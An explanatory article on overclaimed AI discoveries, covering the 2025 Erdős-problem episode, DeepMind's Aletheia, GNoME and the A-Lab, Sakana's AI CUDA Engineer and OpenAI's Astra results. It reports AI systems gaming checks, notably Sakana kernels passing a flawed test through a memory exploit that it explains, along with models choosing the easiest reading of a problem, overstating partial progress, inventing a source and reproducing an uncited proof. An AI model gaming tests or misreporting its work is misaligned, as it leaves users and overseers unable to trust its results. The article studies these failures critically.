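# Overclaimed AI breakthroughs and the rewarding of apparent insight

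## What an overclaimed breakthrough is, and what it means to reward apparent insight

An overclaimed AI breakthrough is an announcement that credits an AI system with a greater discovery than the evidence supports. Announcements of AI discoveries have become common since 2025, especially in mathematics, where large language models (systems trained to produce text, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini) now write proofs that professionals take seriously. Some of the announced discoveries were already in the literature, as with the ten problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős that GPT-5 supposedly solved in October 2025. Others were wrong or answered an easier question than the one people cared about, and some held up. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) describes a single month, around October 2026, in which breakthroughs on many famous problems were claimed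 for AI-generated work, and grants that many of the claimed results are correct.

One proposed cause of the overclaims is that people reward apparent insight. Nobody can measure insight directly when a model produces an answer or a company posts a result, so developers train models on what looks like insight, and the public gives its attention to the same thing. Whether this explains the false claims is an open question, and answering it requires defining some terms.

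### The five parts of a breakthrough claim

In an invented case, an online list of open problems includes the question of whether one can place as many points as one likes in the plane so that the distance between any two is a whole number. A company posts that its AI system has proved the answer is yes, and that this settles a question open for decades.

The post makes five claims: that the proof is correct, that it answers the question the problem's author meant to ask, that nobody had proved the result before, that the answer matters to mathematics, and that the system found the proof rather than the people prompting it. A statement that makes all five is a breakthrough claim, and any one of them can be false on its own.

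Most obviously, a claimed breakthrough can be wrong. A single error can make a proof fail even when the question was real, unsolved and important. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts from a large collection of AI-written results because a shared sign error invalidated a construction that supported them (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *From Solvers to Research*).

A proof can be flawless and still not solve the intended problem. If the points in the invented problem lie on a straight line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, every distance between them is a whole number. The problem's author surely meant to forbid that, but whoever typed up the list left the condition out. Such accidents are common. Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on Erdős problems that a website listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues,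 2026) reports that 50 of the agent's 63 technically correct solutions relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend.

A milder form of the same failure is to report a restricted result as a famous one. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the interesting zeros of a function important in the study of prime numbers lie on the line where the real part of the variable is 1/2. One of the OpenAI manuscripts claims only that a stated family of such functions has no zeros where the real part exceeds 7/8. Jiang and colleagues point out that this is not the full hypothesis. OpenAI's notes give the bound precisely, so the overclaim begins only when somebody describes the result as a solution of the Riemann hypothesis.

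A result is not novel if it is a rediscovery, meaning that the AI system got it right but it was already in the literature. For example, Aletheia found a correct counterexample for problem 397 on the Erdős website, but the problem turned out to be a variant of one from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the high-school mathematics olympiad. "Open" on that website means roughly that at least one professional searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one. Feng and colleagues raise a subtler worry about "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model may reproduce an argument it absorbed during training without any sign to the user that the argument has an author.

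The team judged that none of the five Aletheia solutions that seemed new was important enough to make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of graduate exercises. A companion report, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), proposes grading significance from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark of generational importance), and places the best of the five at 1.

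The same report grades credit on a separate scale, with one level for mainly human work, one for real collaboration and one for results whose mathematical core came entirely from the AI. If a chat with a model only leads a mathematician to the key idea, the result counts as mainly human. Credit is hard for outsiders to judge because, as Mossel (2026) observes in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, discovery claims generally appear without the transcript of the conversation, so nobody can tell how much the scientists supplied in their prompts. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) allows that a sceptic can credit people with all the joint discoveries so far and regard AI as a tool they used.

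Software can settle only a little of this. In formal verification, somebody writes a statement and its proof in a strict computer language, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step. A pass establishes the statement exactly as encoded. Lean would accept the straight-line proof. A pass also doesn't show that a theorem is new, and comparing the theorem with Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, doesn't reliably show it either. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) explains that this comparison counts as new any trivial statement that nobody has added to the library, and overlooks results that exist only in ordinary papers.

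### Overclaims, errors, lies and hallucinations

An overclaim is a claim that goes beyond the evidence its maker had or could readily have obtained. A person, a company or a model can overclaim, with or without meaning to mislead anyone. An overclaim can also turn out to be true. A company that announces a proof no competent person has read has overclaimed, even if a year of refereeing later shows that the proof is correct.

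A narrower definition suits AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, count an overclaim when an agent claims in its final report to have done work that its log contradicts, such as reading a file it never opened. Their test doesn't require guessing the agent's intentions or judging the quality of its work.

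Suppose the company in the invented case had asked two specialists to read the proof and search the literature, and both had missed an offhand remark in an old paper. Its claim would have been an honest error rather than an overclaim, because it was false but no stronger than the evidence. The distinction depends on what counts as "readily", and the boundary is blurry in practice. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions by Aletheia. The count fell to five as they traced the literature and consulted outside experts, and they describe this last stage as the longest and most arduous of the project. If they had announced nine, a reasonable person could have called it either an overclaim or bad luck.

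Lying requires saying something false with the aim of giving someone else a false belief. A language model's words alone can't reveal whether it has that aim. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have mixed evidence available but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The sentence is identical in all three cases, but only the last resembles a lie. To identify a case of this last kind, Shi and colleagues require evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents the deception as a means to that objective, and chose the output for that reason.

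People can make false claims by mistake, by lying, or because they are indifferent to the truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care what is true. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that language models belong with the bullshitters, because their training rewards the impression an answer makes.

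An ordinary hallucination is a false statement about the world or a document, such as a citation of a paper that does not exist. A reader can detect one by checking the world or the document, but detecting an overclaim requires checking what evidence the claimant had. The two often occur together, as when someone announces a proof that relies on an invented lemma. But a claim can also overstate without inventing anything. "Our system solved a problem listed as open" may be literally true even if the system only rediscovered an existing solution. Shi and colleagues call this pragmatic distortion. All 50 deception benchmarks they surveyed tested for invented content, but only three addressed distortion at all.

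### How training works, and where a judge's impression enters

A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable settings. In pretraining, a program feeds it huge amounts of text and adjusts the settings to make it better at predicting the next fragment of a word. The resulting model continues text plausibly, so it can write in the style of a proof whether or not a proof exists.

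Developers then train the model towards answers people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first show the model examples of good answers. Next, human raters pick the better answer from each pair, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. Finally, they have the original model write many answers, score each with the reward model, and adjust the original model's settings to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

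When comparing answers, a rater who can't check them still has to choose, and may go by how fluent or complete they seem. The reward model learns from that choice along with better-informed ones. Truth still has some influence, because raters know some answers and usually mark down a falsehood they spot, so DeVilling goes too far in concluding that it has none. That influence weakens as the subject gets harder for the rater, and research mathematics is among the hardest subjects.

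A verifiable reward replaces the rater with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches a key or a program passes its tests. A rater's impression can't affect the reward, but flaws the check doesn't test for go unpenalized. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to reason before it predicts which of two research ideas will do better. Rewarding correct predictions and proper formatting at first produced incomplete reasoning and consistent reward hacking. The reward worked as intended only after training on examples of full reasoning. Using formal proofs doesn't fully solve this problem. Jiang and colleagues cite audits in which a weak automatic check of Lean proofs accepted hidden assumptions, including Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

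All of these rewards are proxy rewards, measurable stand-ins for something developers want and can't measure directly. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without doing what the proxy was meant to measure. The model doesn't have to plan this, since training strengthens whatever scored well.

A speaker is well calibrated when statements made with 70% confidence are true about 70% of the time. DeVilling shows how a well-calibrated model could still mislead. The model's internal confidence is 70% on each of fifty questions, and it gets thirty-five right, so its calibration is perfect. But it states every answer as fact, so the reader gets no warning that fifteen are wrong. For breakthrough claims, the wording matters more than the internal confidence because newspapers print the wording.

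### Why reward insight at all

If designers only punish harm and don't reward discovery, a system can avoid every punishment by doing nothing useful. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI and human wellbeing in *Positive Alignment*: training that only steers away from bad outcomes allows a wide range of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe" and gives the system no target within it. In research, a system could likewise avoid every error by never making a conjecture, so anyone who wants discoveries has to reward something that resembles them.

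The worth of a research idea often becomes clear only years later, when others have or haven't built on it, which is too late to use in training. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) note in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that most idea-generating systems therefore learn from qualities a judge can rate immediately, such as novelty, clarity and feasibility. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) calls this kind of work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement makes systematic errors.

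Kale and colleagues tried to do better by using the past. They took some 100,000 computer science papers, extracted from each its research goal and its main idea, and sorted the papers into five bands by citations per year. On half of them they trained a reward model to guess the band from the goal and the idea. A second model then wrote four ideas for a given goal, and the reward model gave each idea 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 or 5 points. Training looks at each score relative to its group:

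$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where r is the idea's score, μ the average of the four and σ their standard deviation. If the scores are 5, 2.5, 2.5 and 0, the top idea gets +1.41, the bottom one −1.41 and the middle two nothing, so the model shifts towards writing ideas like the first and away from ideas like the last.

Citations are a real outcome, so they are a better signal than a rater's hunch. But a new idea has no citations yet, so the reward model has to score it from a paragraph of text. Training therefore rewards whatever in the paragraph tends to go with being cited, and the reward model picked the right band for only 48.0% of test papers (GPT-5, without special training, was right for 27.7%). *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a similar scheme built on pairs of titles and abstracts. Kale and colleagues object to learning from abstracts with unrelated goals, because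 a reward model can then pick up on fashionable topics or the phrasing of results.

Apparent insight is the name for these features, the ones that make an output look like a discovery to a judge: the language of novelty, confidence, elegance. They aren't worthless. Good ideas probably have them more often than bad ones, or nobody would use them as a guide. The thesis that rewarding them breeds overclaims runs in four steps:

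1. Judges see signs of a discovery's value and not the value itself.
2. The signs are cheaper to produce than the discovery.
3. Training and publicity both select on the signs.
4. Overclaims therefore multiply.

Checking a paper still takes effort, even though writing one now takes almost none. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical system that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct. A mathematician who wants to rely on any of them must still check them all, because the flawed paper looks like the rest.

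Each step can also fail. Where a cheap and complete check exists, judges do see the thing itself, and the argument stops at step 1. Formal verification comes close to this for the correctness of a proof. If the thesis is right, overclaims in mathematics should then gather in the parts of a breakthrough claim that no machine checks: the intended question, novelty, importance and credit. (The formal version of the argument adds conditions on how closely signs and value go together.)

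### Three explanations, and what would tell them apart

According to the training explanation, models overclaim because their training rewarded outputs that looked like success or insight. If so, the exaggeration should already be in the model's raw text before any person retells it, and it should be worst on tasks that graders could not check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports a similar pattern, in which current models oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on tasks that are difficult or that a program can't easily verify. This is weak evidence, though, because hard tasks also produce more innocent mistakes. A much stronger test would be to train two copies of one model that differ only in their rewards and see whether their claims diverge.

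DeepMind's engineers saw a possible sign of this while building Aletheia. A model that missed a flaw while writing a proof could often identify it in a separate step, when given the finished proof without the reasoning that led to it. Feng and colleagues suggest that training may reward the model for guessing or bluffing. They also suggest that a long chain of reasoning may make its own conclusion seem better supported than it is, and they don't choose between the two explanations.

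According to the announcement explanation, overclaims come mainly from people and companies who gain by announcing discoveries. A sign of this would be a press release that makes bolder claims than the model made in the transcript. Mossel describes how this can happen. In his account, models are typically careful not to call a result their own discovery, but when asked, they report that a search found no earlier source, and the user then declares the result new. Feng and colleagues write that mathematicians also have an incentive to overstate the AI's part in their work, because it brings publicity. The explanation also predicts that reports of success will leave out the denominator, which is the number of attempts made. The omission matters because one solved problem means something different after three attempts than after two thousand.

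The plain-error explanation is that even careful people with no incentive to overclaim will announce some false discoveries, because old papers are hard to find and problem lists contain mistakes. If so, overclaims will shrink with better literature search and cleaner problem statements even if incentives stay the same, and people with nothing to gain will make them about as often. The fall from nine new Aletheia solutions to five supports this explanation, since the team was checking its own work before publication and still kept finding that it had counted too many. We shouldn't infer anything from the corrections all lowering the count, because rechecking only the claimed successes can't raise it.

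Aletheia's misread problems show how hard it is to separate the explanations. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng and colleagues say that the model tends to choose whichever reading of an ambiguous question is easiest to answer, and they liken this to reward hacking. The Erdős study attributes most of the ambiguity to the fact that nobody had given Aletheia the website's definitions of its technical terms. The human graders also saw only responses that had passed an automatic screen for likely correctness. A misreading that made a problem harder would seldom have produced a passable proof, so the misreadings that reached the graders would mostly be ones that made problems easier, even if the model had misread at random. Running the same problems again with the definitions supplied, and counting misreadings among the discarded responses too, would help to settle the question.

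All three explanations can be true of one claim. In the invented case, the list omitted a condition, the model may have written up a trivial construction as if it were a major theorem, and the company posted it without asking a geometer. To divide the blame, a reader would need the model's raw output and the full record of attempts, which Mossel finds are rarely published by those who announce such results.

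## The October 2025 claim that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, published more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of problems, mostly about whole numbers, networks and ways of counting things. He offered cash for solutions to some of them, from $10 to several thousand dollars. A few became central to their fields, but he mentioned others only in passing, and mathematicians may not have seriously attempted those since.

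In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to keep track of the Erdős problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he built it for his own use and thought that perhaps nobody else would visit. Each problem has a number, a page and a status, roughly "open" or "solved". *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open on 31 October 2025.

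Bloom marks a problem "open" if he hasn't seen a paper that solves it, and such papers are easy to miss because the solutions are as scattered as the questions. Mehtaab Sawhney, one of Bubeck's co-authors, spent some time on problem 490 as a graduate student before he came across a 1976 paper that had solved it, with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". Between January 2024 and August 2025, the status of 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from open to solved, and for some of them the proof was already years old.

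### From "listed as open" to "previously unsolved"

One evening in October 2025, Sawhney, by then a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed problem 339 while browsing the site. It concerns any set of whole numbers whose members, added at most r at a time, produce every large enough number. The question is whether the sums of exactly r different members must make up more than a vanishing share of all whole numbers. Sawhney told Scientific American, in *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, that some of the site's problems looked too approachable to be open. He gave a screenshot of the page to GPT-5 Pro, a version of OpenAI's model that reasons for longer, which returned a reference to a published solution.

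Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X on 12 October that GPT-5 had solved an Erdős problem "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". He put the word "solved" in quotation marks and called the model "superhuman at literature search", making it clear that GPT-5 had found an existing solution rather than a new proof. eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) quotes the post.

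Sawhney had meanwhile contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and together they used the model to look for more lost solutions. Sellke then posted that it had turned up solutions to ten problems "listed as open", along with significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, relayed the news by writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

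Sellke described the problems as "listed as open" on a website, but Weil called them "previously unsolved," which means that nobody had solved them. The difference matters because "finding" a proof can mean either inventing it or looking it up. Both meanings fit a problem that is only listed as open, but an unsolved problem has no proof to look up, so GPT-5 would have had to invent one. The word "unsolved" therefore made a successful literature search sound like ten discoveries, and "open for decades" suggested that they were difficult ones.

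Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and he personally hadn't known about those papers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the affair embarrassing. Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend, only to be smacked down* that Weil deleted his post and acknowledged the error, saying he had misunderstood Sellke.

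The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers echoed Weil's claim before most of the posts disappeared, and it criticises Bubeck for writing "found solutions" when he knew what the model had contributed. The criticism is fair, since his post of 12 October had drawn the distinction that the later phrase blurred, although the phrase by itself was imprecise rather than false.

Some critics exaggerated in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them "as its own". But the model had given Sawhney a reference to somebody else's paper, so it had not presented the answer as its own.

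### The search behind the posts

On 20 November, Bubeck and his co-authors published a fuller account of GPT-5's work, which is the source of the figures above. Its chapter on literature search includes the ten problems as cases where GPT-5 found previously published solutions. The solution to one of them, problem 883, covers only the second of the problem's two parts. The account lists ten partial results, rather than the eleven reported in the posts.

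The same account describes one real contribution to an open problem, number 848, which wasn't among Weil's ten. A new idea from GPT-5, combined with earlier suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site, allowed Sawhney and Sellke to settle it.

For every problem marked open, the researchers gave GPT-5 a link to the page or a screenshot of it, and told it to look for a solution or partial progress despite the label. They ran many of these requests automatically and used GPT-5 again to filter the replies. The search found complete solutions to ten of roughly 700 problems. That result is hard to judge because nobody knows how many forgotten solutions there were to find, but there were more than ten. Feng and colleagues identified older solutions to eight further problems that the site still marked open in December, most of which had been on the site in October.

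Some of the ten solutions would have been very hard to find by keyword. Problem 1043 concerns the shadow that a certain region of the plane casts on a line. The mathematician Christian Pommerenke answered it in 1961 in a brief aside between two theorems, and even the published review of his paper did not mention it. Most of the work was in an earlier paper he wrote in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that the researchers could check it.

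Problem 515 is whether, for certain functions, there is always a path to infinity along which a particular family of integrals stays finite. The paper that settles it doesn't mention Erdős or the problem. It proves a more general theorem about subharmonic functions, and a reader has to notice that the logarithm of the size of Erdős's function is subharmonic. That logarithm goes to minus infinity wherever the function is zero, so the theorem applies only if the paper's definition of subharmonic allows this. GPT-5 helped the researchers find the passages showing that it does.

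This kind of search produces no new theorem, but it saves mathematicians from wasting time on questions that somebody has already answered. A failed search is useful too. Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao began posting reports that GPT-5 and other models had found nothing on a given problem, which Bubeck and colleagues describe as a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. Scientific American reported that by February 2026 AI tools had helped change the status of about 100 problems to solved, mostly through literature search. *Erdős problems in the AI era* shows that 645 of 1,221 problems were still open or unresolved on 17 October 2026.

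### Who or what inflated the claim

If training had caused the October overclaim, the exaggeration should appear in GPT-5's own replies. Bubeck and colleagues say they saw no case in which the model pretended to have found a correct reference, though it was sometimes "overly enthusiastic" about partial progress. Half of them worked for OpenAI, which sells the model, but Bloom, who was criticising the company at the time, agreed that the papers GPT-5 found solved the problems. The training explanation predicts this kind of enthusiasm about partial results, but the enthusiasm can't account for Weil's claim, whose error concerned the ten complete solutions. The episode is also a weak test of training in general, since the researchers had asked the model for other people's papers, so it had little occasion to claim a discovery of its own.

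Another case in the same collection is a better test of the model. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many constraints an error-correcting code needs to exclude a certain family of patterns, one for each group of points in a network of n points. The question had interested them for years. At first GPT-5 kept giving an answer of about n, with a series of faulty arguments and an invented forum thread in which someone had supposedly confirmed the figure. When the two challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof that the number is at least n/2, rounded down. They then showed, without GPT-5's help, that this many constraints are enough.

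They were excited to have settled the question until they learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had given the same answer in a short paper nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had presented Alon's exact proof without naming him. They later asked GPT-5 Pro about the question in a fresh conversation, and this time it cited Alon.

The training explanation could account for the false confidence in the first answer, but so could ordinary error, and nobody compared this model with one trained differently. The missing citation is a separate fault. GPT-5 never described the proof as new, but two experts concluded that it was because the answer gave no source. Someone announcing a result based on such a conversation could overclaim without any deliberate falsehood from a person or the model.

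The announcement explanation better fits the record of Weil's post. The people who ran the search described it correctly, and Weil, an executive, introduced the false word when he retold the result. He said he had misread a colleague's post, which suggests a simple error, and he may well have been sincere. His post was still an overclaim in the sense used here, because the colleague who knew the facts worked at the same company and could have corrected the sentence before Weil published it.

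It is harder to say whether Weil's position made him more likely to misread the post. His mistake flattered OpenAI, but few people would hear of it if an executive mistook a colleague's major result for a modest one. Counting only the mistakes that become news would make any company look biased towards boasting.

### The Erdős claims that followed

The episode drew attention to Bloom's site, and more announcements soon followed. On 30 November 2025, news spread that Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, had proved problem 124 by itself. The problem concerns sums of different powers of one number, such as 1 + 3 + 27 for the number 3. The question is whether, given several starting numbers that meet a certain condition, every large enough whole number can be made by adding at most one such sum for each starting number.

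Bloom commented the same day in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users. He wrote that the proof was correct and answered a question that Erdős had asked in at least one place. But Erdős had asked two versions of the question, and Aristotle had proved the easier one, in which 1 counts as a power. As far as Bloom could tell, the harder version, from a 1996 paper with three co-authors, remained untouched. He speculated that Erdős might always have meant the harder version and miswritten it in two later problem collections.

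Bloom also objected to the phrase "open for 30 years", because it suggests that people had spent those years trying to solve the problem. He had typed it onto the site and moved on. The proof was short, at about the level of a competition problem. The easier version of 124 does have a valid machine-checked proof, but people overstated what that meant.

The next claim concerned a problem that had already been solved. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price had been giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for problem 333, writing that to the best of their knowledge it was the first time a language model had autonomously resolved an Erdős problem that no human had resolved before. Quanta Magazine reports that within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question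 in a 1977 paper. Feng and colleagues write that their team quickly corrected the claim, because DeepMind's agent Aletheia had already identified 333 as solved. Barreto admitted the mistake, said he had now fallen for this twice, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

Barreto and Price made the same kind of mistake as a vice president of OpenAI, even though they weren't promoting a company's model. This is evidence for the plain-error explanation, but being first is also a reward, and students want it as much as anyone.

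Feng and colleagues name two more problems, 281 and 1026, where people announced AI-assisted work as new and later found that the literature already contained the result. They call the work on 281 redundant in one passage, but in a table they still count it among the problems that AI solved autonomously, under a heading that excludes rediscoveries. The novelty of the AI result on 281 is therefore doubtful.

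Even more work was duplicated on problem 397, the Chinese olympiad question described earlier. Aletheia found a counterexample in December 2025, and DeepMind held the result back while its team checked the literature. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle then found the same simple counterexample independently, and no one noticed the 2012 selection test until later. In November 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) still gave 397 as an example of a problem that somebody had already solved.

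Incentives aside, many rediscoveries were to be expected, because in late 2025 AI systems could solve mainly the easy problems on the list. Those are also the problems that a human is most likely to have solved already, perhaps in a remark that doesn't mention Erdős. A problem that an AI has just solved is therefore more likely to have an old solution than a randomly chosen open problem is. Feng and colleagues also find it highly plausible that humans had discovered even the solutions nobody has yet located, but never published them because they seemed too minor. The early mistakes are easier to forgive than the later ones, because after a few such cases anyone announcing a solution should have expected an older one to turn up.

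The claim to have solved Problem 728 is the one that has lasted. The problem is to determine how large a + b − n can be if a! b! divides n! (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a proof that GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted and Aristotle had translated into Lean. According to Sothanaphan's *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the statement on the site was vague, and forum users agreed that Barreto had proved only a partial result. They settled on what Erdős had probably meant, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be strengthened to cover it, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof of that version. KoishiChan, a forum user who had often found old solutions to problems AI was said to have solved, searched for an earlier solution to this one and found none.

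The theorem states that the gap can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n, even when a and b both stay well below n. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so that k is the gap. The problem then becomes to find m and k such that

$$\binom{m+k}{k} \ \text{divides} \ \binom{2m}{m}.$$

Ernst Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that a prime p divides the number on the right once for every carry in adding m to itself in base p. For example, adding 3 to itself in base 2 takes two carries, and the corresponding number, 20, is divisible by 2 exactly twice. So the proof needs an m that produces many carries for every small prime, while none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of one of those primes. Counting the unsuitable values between M and 2M shows that at least one suitable value remains when M is large enough.

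In 2015 the mathematician Carl Pomerance had used the same method, which combines Kummer's theorem with the same treatment of digits, to study a simpler divisibility question. He kept k fixed, whereas the AI proof lets k grow with log m. When forum users asked him about the proof, Pomerance said his argument could probably be modified to give a similar result, using a lemma identical to one in the AI proof. He then wrote up the extension. Tao accordingly described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously" and said that, as far as he knew, the result was not in the existing literature, though similar results by similar methods were. Liu, writing ten months after the proof, describes 728 as open when the AI solved it, but minor and within reach of known methods.

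## Other announced discoveries that were corrected, disputed or confirmed

Most of the false Erdős claims involved proofs that were correct but not new. Other announcements failed because the result was wrong or because someone else deserved part of the credit. The best-known early cases come from materials science.

### Crystals from GNoME and the A-Lab

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a neural network that predicts whether a proposed crystal would be stable, had found 2.2 million new crystal structures. DeepMind singled out about 380,000 of them as the most stable. At the same time, a team in Berkeley, California, reported that a robotic laboratory called the A-Lab had tried to make 58 new compounds over 17 days and had succeeded with 41.

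The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined DeepMind's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many entries were minor variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Nearly all of the 2.2 million materials were predictions, but calling them "discoveries" suggested that someone had made them. DeepMind stood by its paper.

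Another group, including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, reviewed the A-Lab's results and concluded that the robots had made no new materials. In the predicted crystals, each metal had its own positions. In real crystals, similar metals often share positions at random, and chemists already knew many of these disordered versions. The ordered and disordered versions can have similar X-ray patterns, so software set up to look for the ordered version may report success when the robot has made the disordered one. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab, replied that his team had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and acknowledged that a person could analyse the patterns better.

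The dispute over the A-Lab was about novelty, as in the Erdős cases, but part of the problem was an automatic check that was too easy to pass. Such a check does more harm when a system searches for results that pass it.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

AI models run on graphics chips, and programmers write code for Nvidia's chips in a language called CUDA. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Most researchers use the ready-made kernels in PyTorch, a software library. A faster kernel that gives the same answers is worth money immediately, because companies run these operations billions of times.

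In February 2025 Sakana AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes CUDA kernels. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim that the system "robustly discovered" kernels for common operations, with speed-ups as high as 10 to 100 times over PyTorch. Speed-ups that large were exceptional even by Sakana's own figures. The company tried 250 tasks and reported improvements on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times.

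The system used language models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 to translate a PyTorch operation into CUDA. It then improved the result by a kind of artificial evolution, in which the models write many variants, a test program runs them, and the best ones serve as the starting point for the next round. To count as a success, a kernel had to give the same output as PyTorch. Its score was then

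$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{\text{running time of the PyTorch version}}{\text{running time of the new kernel}}.$$

After Sakana published its kernels, users on X soon ran them. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown where the company had promised a speedup. Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, blamed a subtle bug in Sakana's code. Another user, main_horse, found that some kernels had passed the test without doing the required computation.

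Sakana posted a correction on 22 February, which the page *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. The company thanked main_horse and wrote that the system had found a way to "cheat". In some cases, a memory exploit in the evaluation code had "allowed it to avoid checking for correctness". Sakana apologised, tightened its tests and promised to revise the paper. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), which had repeated the original claim, added the admission at the top two days later.

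A memory exploit of this type can be very simple. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one that its researchers saw on KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing tasks on which Sakana had also tested its system. The test program first runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the right answer in the chip's memory. It then runs the new kernel, which does nothing. If the chip has assigned the new kernel the same stretch of memory for its output, the test program reads the old answer there and finds a perfect match. If PyTorch took 10 milliseconds and the empty kernel took 0.1, the formula would give a speed-up of 100.

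The search makes such accidents far more likely to reach the final results. In an invented example, suppose that one kernel in a thousand happens to skip the work, and that the system tries 3,000 kernels for a task. The chance that at least one of them skips the work is

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%.$$

That kernel will beat every kernel that does the computation, because it does no work. An ordinary timing bug would make some kernels look faster and others slower, but when a search keeps only the fastest, nearly all the errors that remain make kernels look faster than they are.

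This case fits the idea of a proxy reward better than any other in this section. The developers wanted fast and correct kernels, but their program rewarded kernels that scored as fast and correct on a flawed test. The false figures could appear without anyone boasting. The claim failed on correctness, and it was an overclaim because Sakana could readily have found the problem, as outsiders did within days using what the company had published.

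The case is weaker evidence about how training shapes models. The evolutionary search selected programs, and such a search can produce false results without changing the language models that write the programs. Plain error is also part of the explanation, since human programmers wrote the faulty test. But their mistake would have mattered much less if they had used the test only to time a few kernels written by hand.

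Better testing can reduce the problem. The Stanford researchers tightened their tests and published guidance on how to judge whether a claimed speed-up is plausible. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* describes a study of the same failure in thousands of runs by agents built on three leading models. In that study, the researchers also evaluated the agents' code on a set of real tasks to see whether gains in the visible score carried over.

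### The ten Astra results

Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results from Astra, a language model it had not yet released. It described each as resolving or advancing a "long-standing open problem" and said the computing for all ten cost $2,000. According to its press release, the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade".

Specialists read the nearly 250-page paper over the following days, and some objected to that sentence. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes two objections. One concerns a result that improves the best estimate of how tightly equal-sized balls can fill a box in 1,000 dimensions or more. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, said the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, which the paper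 presented as its own.

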